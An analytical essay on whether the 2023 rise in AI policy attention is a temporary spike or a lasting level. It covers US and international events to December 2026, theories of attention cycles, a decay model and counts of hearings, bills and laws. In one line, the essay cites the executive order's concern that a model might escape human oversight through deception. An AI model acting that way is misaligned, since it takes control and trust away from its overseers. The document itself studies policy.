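# Was the 2023 surge in AI governance an anomaly or a lasting baseline?

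## What happened to AI policy between 2022 and 2026

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and public institutions through which governments try to control how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. For years it was a minor subject. The G7, a group of large, rich democracies, had mentioned AI in its declarations since 2016, but *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) found that AI was not central to the 2021 and 2022 summits. In 2023 governments suddenly turned their attention to the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. By 2025 the US federal government had reversed course, but in 2026 it was again considering regulating frontier models. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether the 2023 surge was temporary or the start of a lasting change.

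### The opening of 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within four months, 58 percent of American adults had heard of it, according to Pew polling that Kraus cites. In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4.

On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. No such pause took place. The letter also called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. It has gathered 31,810 signatures.

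Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) asked the government to consider licensing or registration for the development and release of models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". It also proposed testing models for safety before release, publishing the results, and exploring oversight between governments. Some senators supported the idea immediately. The law firm Pillsbury listed three Democrats (Durbin, Welch and Booker) and one Republican (Graham) among the senators who supported a federal AI agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM, another witness, preferred a narrower approach. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, she urges Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

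Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, released its *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single 22-word sentence says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no particular policy. The Center wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders did not sign.

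President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Its text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), sets out eight principles, including safety and security, workers' interests, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The most concrete requirement for frontier developers was to report to the government. Until the Commerce Department chose other thresholds, this applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to share the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and describe how they protected the model from theft. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20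 operations per second, fast enough to reach 10^26 in about twelve days. The order required much less than Altman had proposed, since a company had to tell the government about its model but did not need a licence to release it.

On 1 and 2 November the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies suited to their own circumstances, and meet again in 2024, but they took on no binding duties. A government statement to the UK Parliament lists two further results: a scientific report led by Bengio and the world's first AI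 Safety Institute, a public body that tests models and researches their safety. The United States launched its own institute the same month.

### Catastrophic risk and other harms

The advocates were people and organisations that pressed governments to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. Prominent academics such as Hinton and Bengio lent them authority. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) describes how such policy organisations saw a policy window open after ChatGPT and worked hard to use it. A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Company executives are harder to classify. Several signed the extinction statement, and Altman asked Congress to require licences, but their firms also built and sold the models in question. Opponents described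 testing requirements that suited the leading developers as regulatory capture, meaning rules an industry shapes for its own benefit.

Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass harm from AI, either because someone misuses a system or because people lose control of it. Executive Order 14110 describes both in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model might help non-experts make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically find and exploit software flaws across a wide range of targets, or escape human oversight through deception. In 2023 these dangers were mostly still in the future. Leicht, who thinks the evidence for them is strong, points out that the window opened before most of the truly harmful capabilities had appeared.

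Discrimination, fraud and deepfakes (fake but convincing video or audio of real people) are a different kind of harm. They already had victims in 2023, usually individuals or particular groups. They often break laws that predate the technology, since a lender that discriminates using software is still discriminating. They also need different remedies. A regulator can check a hiring tool for bias at the firm that uses it, but a check on whether a model helps to build a biological weapon has to take place at the developer, preferably before anyone outside has access. Montgomery's proposal to regulate uses is therefore well suited to hiring bias but poorly suited to weapons risks.

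Some people thought concern about extinction competed for attention with concern about existing harms. TechTarget reported the objection that society should deal with the existing bias of AI systems instead of a hypothetical extinction. Those warning about extinction did not separate the two concerns as sharply. The pause letter raised propaganda and lost jobs alongside loss of control over civilisation, and the Center for AI Safety said in its press release that it was crucial to address the harms people were already suffering.

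The 2023 Senate hearing dealt mostly with AI's everyday harms rather than extinction. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, opened by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and read by a clone of his voice. He then named disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and impersonation fraud, and described the loss of millions of jobs as perhaps "the biggest nightmare". Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, did ask whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb, but a senator could support a new AI agency because of the everyday harms, without considering extinction.

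The executive order mixed catastrophic risk with other concerns. Its first section mentions fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and harm to workers and competition before national security, and only one of its eight principles is specifically about safety and security. Catastrophic risk appears in more technical provisions, such as the reporting duty and measures against biological weapons, which included screening orders for synthetic DNA. Bletchley came closest to what the advocates wanted. The declaration's opening paragraphs acknowledge bias, privacy and deceptive content and call them critically important before turning to frontier AI. Counting all the AI policy of 2023 as policy on catastrophic risk would therefore overstate how much catastrophic risk policy there was.

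The term "AI safety" made matters worse because it could refer to either kind of harm. Kraus writes that some Republicans believe the phrase is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with censorship around race and gender.

### From the bills of 2024 to December 2026

In 2024 the debate shifted to binding law. The European Union passed its AI Act, which includes rules for general-purpose models. Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed one of the main American state laws on AI. In California, SB 1047, a frontier-model safety bill, failed after a public fight. Governments held a second AI safety summit, this time in Seoul, and in November a new international network of AI safety institutes met in San Francisco.

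The federal government reversed course in 2025. Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January, according to a note in the U.S. Code, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, and a further order in the Federal Register (2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under it. In February Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's closing statement. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The G7's statement on AI that year did not contain the word "safety". Congress considered a ban on most state AI laws, while states including California, Texas and Utah kept passing new ones. In September the Future of Life Institute published another statement calling for a prohibition on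 superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it.

Frontier regulation returned in 2026, at first through the White House. In June Trump signed an order allowing voluntary government reviews of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The same month Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a government directive, and OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 29 September the White House presented another executive order and an accord with the industry, and Vance expressed a preference for working with AI companies over regulating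 them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). On 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders set the first deadlines under this accord, which *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes as nonbinding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). In the same week two new proposals joined a revised bill in Congress, and all three would let the government block dangerous models.

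### The dispute

One reading is that the policy window that opened in 2023 was a fluke. On this view, a startling product frightened politicians for a few months, and advocates mistook the fright for a change in what governments were willing to do. Much of the support for this view comes from Leicht's December 2024 retrospective. Leicht judged the window too small for advocates' ambitions and doubted that their campaigns had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely. Kraus adds that the retreat extended beyond the United States. France, which had earlier proposed to extend the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules in late 2023, a year before Trump's election.

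The opposing view is that 2023 permanently changed the politics of AI and the federal reversal temporarily hid the change. The three bills of December 2026 are the best evidence for this view. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call the drafts an "immensely positive sign" in *The strongest AI bills yet* and note that none would override stronger state laws. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a licence before the release of an advanced model, which is close to what Altman had suggested to the Senate in May 2023. But none of the three is law, and only one had a Republican sponsor.

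In the same essay, Leicht also expects more opportunities for policymaking as the risks become more concrete, and so belongs only partly to the first camp. This suggests a third possibility, in which attention fades after each shock and returns with the next, each time starting from a higher level.

Which reading people accept affects where they put their money and what they work on. A funder who thinks the surge was a fluke would spend little on lobbying for binding law in ordinary years and more on technical research, or on public bodies like the safety institutes, which Leicht considers the better investment of the first window. A funder who thinks the change will last can pay for permanent staff in Washington and the state capitals, because next year's legislature should be about as receptive as this year's. Researchers who expect steady demand from governments have reason to work out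 audit standards and reporting thresholds in detail, while those who expect indifference would do better to choose work that is useful even if no law ever uses it.

How much campaigners should ask for, and when, depends on whether attention will last. If it will, they can begin with modest rules and strengthen them later. Leicht concludes that advocates who thought 2023 was their only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder, while those who expected other chances had reason to hold back.

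## What "anomaly" and "durable baseline" mean, and what each predicts

Calling 2023 an anomaly or a durable baseline is a forecast about the years after it. People who say "anomaly" usually mean a spike: attention and policy activity rose in 2023 and will fall back to their earlier level. People who say "durable baseline" usually mean a step: both rose to a new level and will stay near it. A third forecast is that they will move in waves, falling after each shock to a level higher than before it, then rising again with the next.

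All three claims allow for high attention just after a shock, so the useful evidence comes from quieter periods. A year without a startling new model or a serious incident supports the spike claim if attention falls back to about its 2022 level, and the step claim if it stays near its 2023 level. The waves claim is harder to test because it predicts both that attention will return and that its floor will rise, and the first can happen without the second. The environmental writer Donella Meadows describes a cycle in which reporters discover a danger, exaggerate it, turn to the doubters and then drop the subject until they discover it again. She had watched this cycle "grind through two full turns on the environment". If alarm returns in this way but the floor doesn't rise, the pattern is only a series of spikes. One higher floor isn't enough to establish waves either, since a step that has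 partly slipped back would look the same.

### Attention, direction and tractability

The dispute also conflates three things that can change independently. Attention is how much notice officials, journalists and the public give to AI. Direction is whether policy tightens or loosens the government's control over developers. Tractability is how much a given effort is likely to change policy, and the relevant change here is binding rules on catastrophic risk.

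Hearings and new bills show attention to an issue, but they are only early steps toward a law. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines a policy idea as successful only when government picks it over its competitors and formally adopts it. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, compared several decades of government activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, and in all three they found more institutional friction, meaning resistance from rules and procedures, at the later stages of policymaking. Hearings can therefore surge while the chance of a binding law barely changes.

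US federal AI policy had clearly reversed direction under Trump by 2025, but politicians were still paying attention to AI. Congress would not have debated a ban on most state AI laws if it had lost interest in AI, and there would have been little to ban if the states had stopped legislating. One could argue that the surge was over because a federal law on frontier models had become less likely, or that it had lasted because politicians were still doing so much about AI. Both could be right, since the first claim is about regulation and the second is about attention.

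Policy work can also continue with little attention. A small public body that tests models does not need regular press coverage, and its staff may get more done without it. So a fall in hearings would not by itself show that the government had stopped working on AI risk.

### Why attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that public alarm about American domestic problems has more to do with a regular cycle of interest and boredom than with changes in the problems themselves. Downs called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

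1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists and may already alarm some experts, but the public takes little notice.
2. In the stage of alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, often after dramatic events, the public becomes frightened and also confident that society can solve the problem fairly soon.
3. People then realise the cost of significant progress. A solution would take a great deal of money and require sacrifices from large groups, some of whom benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
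4. Intense interest gradually declines. Some people are discouraged, some avoid the subject because it frightens them, and some are bored. By now another issue is usually entering its own second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue gets less attention, with "spasmodic recurrences of interest".

The Senate's warm reception of Altman's licensing proposal looks much like the second stage, and the fight over California's SB 1047 looks like the third. A reader who considered only the first four stages would expect a spike.

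Downs's theory as a whole fits repeated waves of attention better than a single spike, because of its fifth stage. Downs wrote that the institutions and programmes governments create during the surge "almost always persist". His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, a product of the War on Poverty that was still running after poverty had faded as a central issue. An old problem may also recapture the public's interest, or parts of it may become attached to the next dominant problem. Downs therefore expected issues that had been through the cycle to receive more attention and effort, on average, than issues the public had not yet discovered.

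Downs observed this pattern but did not measure it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) measured it using 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Peters and Hogwood sorted these events by policy area and decade, and found that almost every area had a clear peak decade. In five areas they judged suitable for comparison (defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation), activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it.

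Individual issues vary widely around this average. Welfare fits Downs well, with 28 events from 1933 to 1959 and 25 in the much shorter period from 1970 to mid-1982. Transportation fits poorly. Its rate fell from about 2.2 events a year before its 1960s peak to 1.8 after it, since the last "decade" in the data covers twelve and a half years. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s but is not among the five, fell from about 2.3 events a year to 1.5. Defence activity rose, but a world war and then the Cold War explain this better than lingering public interest does. The study makes a higher floor of activity after a peak plausible for an issue like AI, but does not show that this is the rule.

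It also counts abolishing an agency as an event, just like founding one, and Peters and Hogwood note that governments may return to an area to undo their predecessors' work. But foundings tended to be more common after a peak than before it, so repeals and reorganisations do not account for the whole increase.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people did not suffer from it, if the arrangements causing it greatly benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not, or was no longer, exciting in itself. Catastrophic risk from AI meets the first condition, because no one had suffered such a catastrophe by 2023. It meets the second because developers and their customers gain from more capable models. It may not meet the third, because each striking new model can make the subject exciting again.

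A larger difference is that Downs had in mind problems that were usually worse before the public noticed them than afterwards, whereas the public noticed frontier AI before most of its dangerous capabilities existed. For attention to fade, people would have to lose interest while the problem was growing. Peters and Hogwood distinguish ordinary domestic issues from those that outside events, such as wars and energy crises, force on a government, and they argue that the second kind should not be expected to fade in the same way. If AI produces such events, the fourth stage may be short.

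Downs's own example, the environment, shows that a decline in attention to an issue doesn't always mean a decline in support. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* reports that pollution largely disappeared from people's answers when pollsters asked them to name the country's biggest problems. The issue had lost salience, the weight people give it against other issues, but support for environmental protection lasted.

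### When attention becomes policy

Downs said little about how governments turn alarm into law. John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* offers a theory of how they do. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* as three streams that run separately. The problem stream holds the issues competing for policymakers' attention, the policy stream holds ideas and worked-out solutions from inside and outside government, and the politics stream holds political conditions such as the national mood. Occasionally a policy window opens and someone can join the three. Kingdon called the people who put time and resources into joining them policy entrepreneurs.

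Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many policy windows open, but most close before anyone can exploit them. Attention tends to shift to another problem before officials can develop a solution from scratch, so the solution may have to exist before the window opens.

Kingdon's account helps explain which proposals got through in 2023. A duty to report large training runs was simple enough to write into an executive order, and a president was willing to sign it. A licensing system would have needed a new law, and probably a new agency with staff able to judge frontier models. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had gained attention before that solution was ready, since Altman had only outlined the idea in his testimony, and Congress had not agreed to act.

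The theory is about opportunities and does not specify how much attention remains after a window closes. It is compatible with a spike, since windows close, and with waves, since others open. It gives little support to a step, because even permanently high concern would not keep a proposal ready and politicians willing to adopt it. The theory is also easy to apply too loosely. DeLeo and colleagues quote an earlier review which found that researchers use Kingdon's terms to mean different things. Because anyone can call a period a window after a law has passed, a stricter test is to identify beforehand which proposal is ready and who has the power and motive to adopt it.

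### How policy can outlast attention

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium fits a step best. In this theory, policy hardly changes for long periods, then changes a lot in short bursts. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes a burst as a jump from one stable level of policy to another, which may be higher or lower.

The mechanism begins with limited attention. A government faces thousands of issues, but Congress and the president can take up only a few at a time. They leave most to small communities of officials, experts and interest groups, which all work at the same time and out of public view. When one interest dominates such a community, Baumgartner and Jones call the arrangement a policy monopoly. It depends on an institution that limits who takes part and on a favourable public image of the activity. Civilian nuclear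 power, for instance, was associated with economic progress and technical expertise.

While the image holds, pressure for change tends to die away, which is negative feedback. The monopoly on nuclear power began to collapse once opponents had linked it with danger and environmental damage. At such moments, new politicians and agencies demand a role in decisions and their involvement draws in others, so a small event can have large effects. This is positive feedback. Baumgartner and colleagues compare the process to a sandpile, where grains fall at a steady rate but some of the landslides are huge.

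Their example of American crime policy shows that spending can keep growing after attention peaks. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968. After that year, the three measures of attention passed their joint peak and stopped moving together, and the issue returned to specialists. Federal spending on crime and justice still doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972, so a count of hearings alone would have missed the main result.

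Such changes can last because the institutions that a burst creates remain after public attention moves elsewhere. Jones and Baumgartner (2010), in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, say these institutions often last for decades, but that the issue's later return to the agenda can destroy and replace them. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a change will go in the direction advocates want, or that a second burst will build on the first.

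AI policy since 2023 contains some of both outcomes. Biden's executive order lasted less than fifteen months. The American safety institute survived under a new name, which is closer to what Peters and Hogwood call succession than to termination. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that a campaign that fails in one part of the American system may succeed in another, and that states sometimes act on problems the national government has not taken up. State law could therefore show a lasting step up while federal policy looked like a brief spike.

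### A model of fading attention

A short equation makes the disagreement about attention more precise. Let A(t) be the amount of attention AI receives t years after a peak:

A(t) = b + s·exp(−kt)

Here b is the lasting level, s is the initial size of the temporary shock on top of it, and k is the rate at which the shock decays. The shock halves about every 0.69/k years. Under the spike claim, b equals the 2022 level. Under the step claim, b is far above that level and s is small.

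At the peak, t is zero and the exponential term equals one, so attention is b + s. Observers in 2023 could see this total but couldn't tell how much of it was b and how much was s. Suppose attention stood at 10 on some index in 2022 and reached 100 at the peak. A spike might have b = 10 and s = 90, while a step might have b = 70 and s = 30, and both add up to 100. Data from before 2023 can't show which occurred, because they show where attention started and the dispute is about where it ends up.

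The first months of decline are not much more help. For small t, the equation is close to

A(t) ≈ (b + s) − skt

so the early slope depends on s multiplied by k. A large shock that fades slowly produces the same slope as a small one that fades fast. If k is 0.5 a year for the spike and 1.5 for the step, the index stands at 89 and 91 after three months, a gap that ordinary month-to-month noise would hide. After three years it stands at 30 and 70. In 2023 itself there was hardly any decline to measure, since new events kept renewing attention from March to November. Someone who was sure of either answer at the end of that year needed evidence from elsewhere, such as the history of other issues.

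Repeated shocks turn the model into waves. Each new shock adds its own decaying term:

A(t) = b + Σ sᵢ·exp(−k(t − tᵢ))

where shock i has size sᵢ and happens at time tᵢ, and the sum covers every shock so far. Take b = 10 again, with k = 0.5 and a shock of size 40 every two years. Part of each shock is still there when the next one arrives. After several rounds attention swings between about 33 and 73 and averages 50. The floor is more than three times the level of 2022 even though b has not changed, and anyone looking at averages over several years could easily take the pattern for a step.

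A floor of this kind depends on further shocks. If they stopped, attention would fall back to 10. Downs expected a higher floor for a different reason, that each surge leaves institutions behind. In the equation, this would raise b itself after a shock. Advocates can rely on a rise in b during a long quiet period, but not on attention left over from recent shocks.

The model lets b, the lasting level of attention, change only after a shock, but that level might rise each year as AI becomes more capable and more people use it. High attention in 2026 would then not show that the events of 2023 had caused it. A(t) also measures only the amount of attention, so a burst of interest in repealing rules would raise it as much as a burst of interest in writing them.

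### What each claim predicts

Some measures are better tests than others. The number of bills mostly tracks attention, because a single legislator can easily introduce one. Laws come later than bills and may reflect earlier alarm. When Peters and Hogwood compared their data with Gallup polls in twelve policy areas, government reorganisation peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven areas and in the following decade in four. An AI law passed in 2025 or 2026 could therefore be a delayed response to the alarm of 2023, so it would not prove that attention was still high when it passed.

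The content of laws shows direction, and whether they bind developers is the closest available sign of tractability. The response to a new incident distinguishes the claims most clearly, if observers wait long enough to see what remains after the alarm passes.

| Measure | Spike | Step | Waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings | Return to about the 2022 level within a few years | Stay near the 2023 level, even in quiet years | Fall in quiet years, rise after each shock, and have a higher low point each time |
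| Bills | Dwindle as sponsors move to other subjects | Keep coming at the 2023 rate or faster | Cluster after shocks, often as revised versions of older drafts |
| Content of laws | Few binding duties on catastrophic risk, and governments repeal or neglect those that exist | Binding duties accumulate and survive changes of government | Governments weaken some rules between shocks, but institutions survive and the next round builds on them |
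| Public salience | Falls back to its 2022 level | Stays well above its 2022 level without new shocks | Jumps after shocks and then falls, though not all the way |
| Response to a new incident | Brief alarm that leaves little law behind | A modest rise in attention, with existing agencies and rules handling the incident | A sharp rise in attention, ready proposals, and policy that goes further than in the previous round |

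## Trends in bills, hearings and regulations from 2023 to 2026

Official activity on AI in the United States has stayed well above its 2022 level. Congress heard more than five times as many witnesses on AI in 2025 as in 2022, and the states passed about three times as many AI laws in 2025 as in 2023. The surge therefore did not end within a year or two, but it could still fade over a decade. The count of state laws includes both those that restrain AI developers and those that help them, so a higher count does not mean that regulation is getting stricter.

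### Witnesses in Congress

Many of the available figures come from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) measures congressional attention by counting the witnesses at hearings on AI. The count rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022, then jumped to 131 in 2023 and was still 102 in 2025.

The report charts the 2024 figure but doesn't print the number. Its totals by subject add up to 422 witnesses from 2017 to 2025, and subtracting the other years leaves 166 for 2024 and 2018 to 2021 combined. If 2024 had about 110 witnesses, for example, 2018 to 2021 would have averaged 14 a year, and 2022 would have been fairly ordinary for the period before ChatGPT. The series ends in 2025, though committees were still approving AI bills in 2026.

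The mix of witnesses has changed. Industry supplied 13 percent of them in the Congress of 2017 and 2018 and 37 percent in the Congress that began in 2025. Over the same period, academics fell from 26 to 15 percent and government officials from 35 to 10 percent, while a mixed group that includes non-profit organisations grew from 26 to 38 percent. Companies and campaigners, who have more of a stake in the outcome, therefore make up a larger share of witnesses than before. General AI governance drew the most witnesses (113), followed by national security and defence (74). The data do not record what witnesses asked for. They also have no separate category for catastrophic risk, so they cannot be used to measure how much attention it received.

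### Growth before ChatGPT

Congress had been taking more interest in AI for years before ChatGPT. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called the Congress of 2019 and 2020 the most AI-focused in history. In those two years, 173 pieces of legislation dealt with AI or contained language about it, and committees commissioned 70 reports on it. The Congressional Research Service published another 243 reports that at least mentioned AI. Mentions of AI across all three types of document more than tripled from the previous Congress.

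The year 2023 stands out even less in the worldwide count of new laws. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) covers 116 countries and territories, which together passed 30 AI-related laws in 2023 and 40 in 2024, both fewer than in the record year of 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so legislators must have started on nearly all of that year's laws before its release.

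Growth was uneven, however. AI came up in 136 US committee reports in 2023 and 2024, 84 percent more than in the two years before, which implies about 74 in 2021 and 2022. If that figure is comparable with the 70 reports of 2019 and 2020, committee interest had nearly levelled off before it jumped. Attention also fell at central banks, which mentioned AI 1,020 times in 2019 but far less in 2020, a drop the 2021 report attributed to the pandemic. Downs's account of how attention fades includes this kind of displacement by a newer problem.

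### How quickly congressional attention is fading

The decay model of the previous section can turn the witness counts into a rate of decay, k. Under the spike claim, the lasting level b is the 2022 figure of 18 witnesses. The excess over that level was then 113 in 2023 and 84 in 2025, so 74 percent of it persisted after two years:

84 = 113·exp(−2k)

k = ln(113/84) / 2 ≈ 0.148 a year

half-life = 0.693 / k ≈ 4.7 years

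At this rate, Congress would still hear from roughly 58 witnesses in 2030, three times as many as in 2022. So even if 2023 was a spike, attention should stay unusually high for several more years, longer than most organisations plan ahead.

The calculation assumes that attention will eventually return to 18, and two data points can't show whether it will. The model has three unknowns, so every value of b from 18 up to just under 102 fits both observations exactly. A higher b simply means that a smaller shock faded faster:

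| Lasting level (b) | Half-life of the shock | Witnesses in 2024 | Witnesses in 2026 | Witnesses in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4.7 years | 115 | 90 | 58 |
| 60 | 2.6 years | 115 | 92 | 71 |
| 100 | 0.5 years | 108 | 101 | 100 |

The first row is a pure spike and the last is close to a pure step. They differ by only seven witnesses in 2024 and eleven in 2026, gaps that a few extra hearings could produce. The difference becomes clear only towards 2030.

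Chance also affects the observed decline. The number of witnesses fell by 29, from 131 in 2023 to 102 in 2025. If witnesses appeared independently of one another, that difference would have a standard error of about 15, the square root of (131 + 102). The real uncertainty is larger because witnesses appear in panels. The true decline could be close to zero or about twice the observed one.

The estimate also depends on how growth before ChatGPT is treated. Witness numbers rose by about 29 percent a year between 2017 and 2022. At that rate, they would have reached 23 in 2023 and 39 in 2025 without any surge. Relative to that trend, the excess fell from 108 in 2023 to 63 in 2025, a half-life of only 2.6 years. On this reading, the shock of 2023 is fading fairly fast, but the underlying level is rising. The model also treats 2023 as a single shock, although striking new AI models kept appearing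 afterwards. Some of the 102 witnesses in 2025 were probably there because of later events. If so, the original shock has faded faster than in any of these estimates.

### Federal bills and regulations

According to Stanford HAI, members of Congress proposed 171 AI-related bills in 2023 and 221 in 2024, almost three times as many as in 2022. Only four passed both chambers in 2024, so the rise in proposals is a poor guide to what Congress is likely to enact.

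Stanford HAI counted one AI-related federal regulation in 2016, 25 in 2023, 59 in 2024 and 58 in 2025. It searches the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and counts both agency rules and presidential orders, whether they tighten or loosen oversight. The 2025 figure includes Trump's order replacing Biden's Executive Order 14110 and an export rule that the government issued in January and rescinded in May. The 2024 figure includes a Federal Election Commission notice explaining that an existing law against misrepresentation applied whatever technology a campaign used.

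The number of AI regulations was similar in 2024 and 2025, but the mix of issuers changed greatly. In 2024 regulations came from 42 agencies, twice as many as in 2023. The Department of Health and Human Services led with 14, and no other body issued more than seven. In 2025 the Executive Office of the President alone issued 28. If the two editions of the AI Index counted regulations in the same way, those not involving the President's office fell from at least 52 to 30, or by more than 40 percent. Thirty is still more than the total for 2023, but much of the apparent plateau consists of presidential orders, several of which promoted AI exports, AI education and fewer restrictions on AI companies.

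### State bills and laws

The states have produced far more AI legislation than Congress. By Stanford HAI's count, they passed fewer than 10 AI-related laws in 2020, 49 in 2023, 131 in 2024 and 150 in 2025. The number of bills grew faster. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, counted fewer than 200 in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*). A copy of the firm's tracker on Longterm Wiki shows 1,561 for 2026 by March. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, published by the privacy association IAPP, also describes the 2026 sessions as the busiest so far for AI proposals.

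A smaller share of state AI bills became law in 2025 than in 2024. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives 99 laws for 2024, about 16 percent of the bills introduced, and 144 for 2025, about 12 percent. The share fell even though more laws passed, because the number of bills nearly doubled.

Estimates of how many AI laws the states passed in 2025 range from about 100 to 159. The lowest is from *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026). The highest is from the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, whose director, Babwah Brennen, reports it in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

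Sources disagree mainly because "AI law" has no fixed meaning. Stanford HAI includes a law only if its final text contains the words "artificial intelligence". This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it leaves out laws that regulate "automated decision systems" without using the phrase. It also includes laws that have little to do with AI, such as a $1.26 billion Massachusetts act on government information technology that set aside $25 million for AI and machine learning.

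MultiState instead bases its count on its clients' interests. Its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) explains that the firm counts study committees, budget items, self-driving vehicles and facial recognition. The firm merges New York's paired bills when it counts laws but not when it counts introductions, and its list for 2025 includes two Virginia bills that the governor signed in 2024. NYU counts laws on data centres separately, and adding the 37 that states passed in 2025 would raise its total from 159 to 196.

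The safest comparisons are between years within one edition of one series, because a tracker's method can change between editions. The 2025 edition of the AI Index counted 27 national AI laws in the United States from 2016 to 2024. The 2026 edition used a new method and counted 25 from 2016 to 2025, although the period was a year longer.

| Measure | Source | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
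| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | Stanford HAI | 18 | 131 | Not printed | 102 | – |
| AI bills proposed in Congress | Stanford HAI | – | 171 | 221 | – | – |
| Federal AI regulations | Stanford HAI to 2024, Stanford HAI for 2025 | – | 25 | 59 | 58 | – |
| State AI bills | MultiState | – | Under 200 | 635 | 1,208 | 1,561 by March |
| State AI laws | Stanford HAI to 2024, Stanford HAI for 2025 | – | 49 | 131 | 150 | – |
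| State AI laws | MultiState | – | – | 99 | 144 | – |
| State AI laws | Babwah Brennen | – | – | – | 159 | 109 by 1 July |

The apparent growth in state AI laws in 2025 came from states that had not been in regular session in 2024. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Subtracting Stanford HAI's cumulative state totals up to 2024 from its totals up to 2025 gives 31 new laws in these four states. The other 46 states passed about 119 laws in 2025, compared with a national total of 131 in 2024, so lawmaking there levelled off or fell slightly after the very large rise of 2024.

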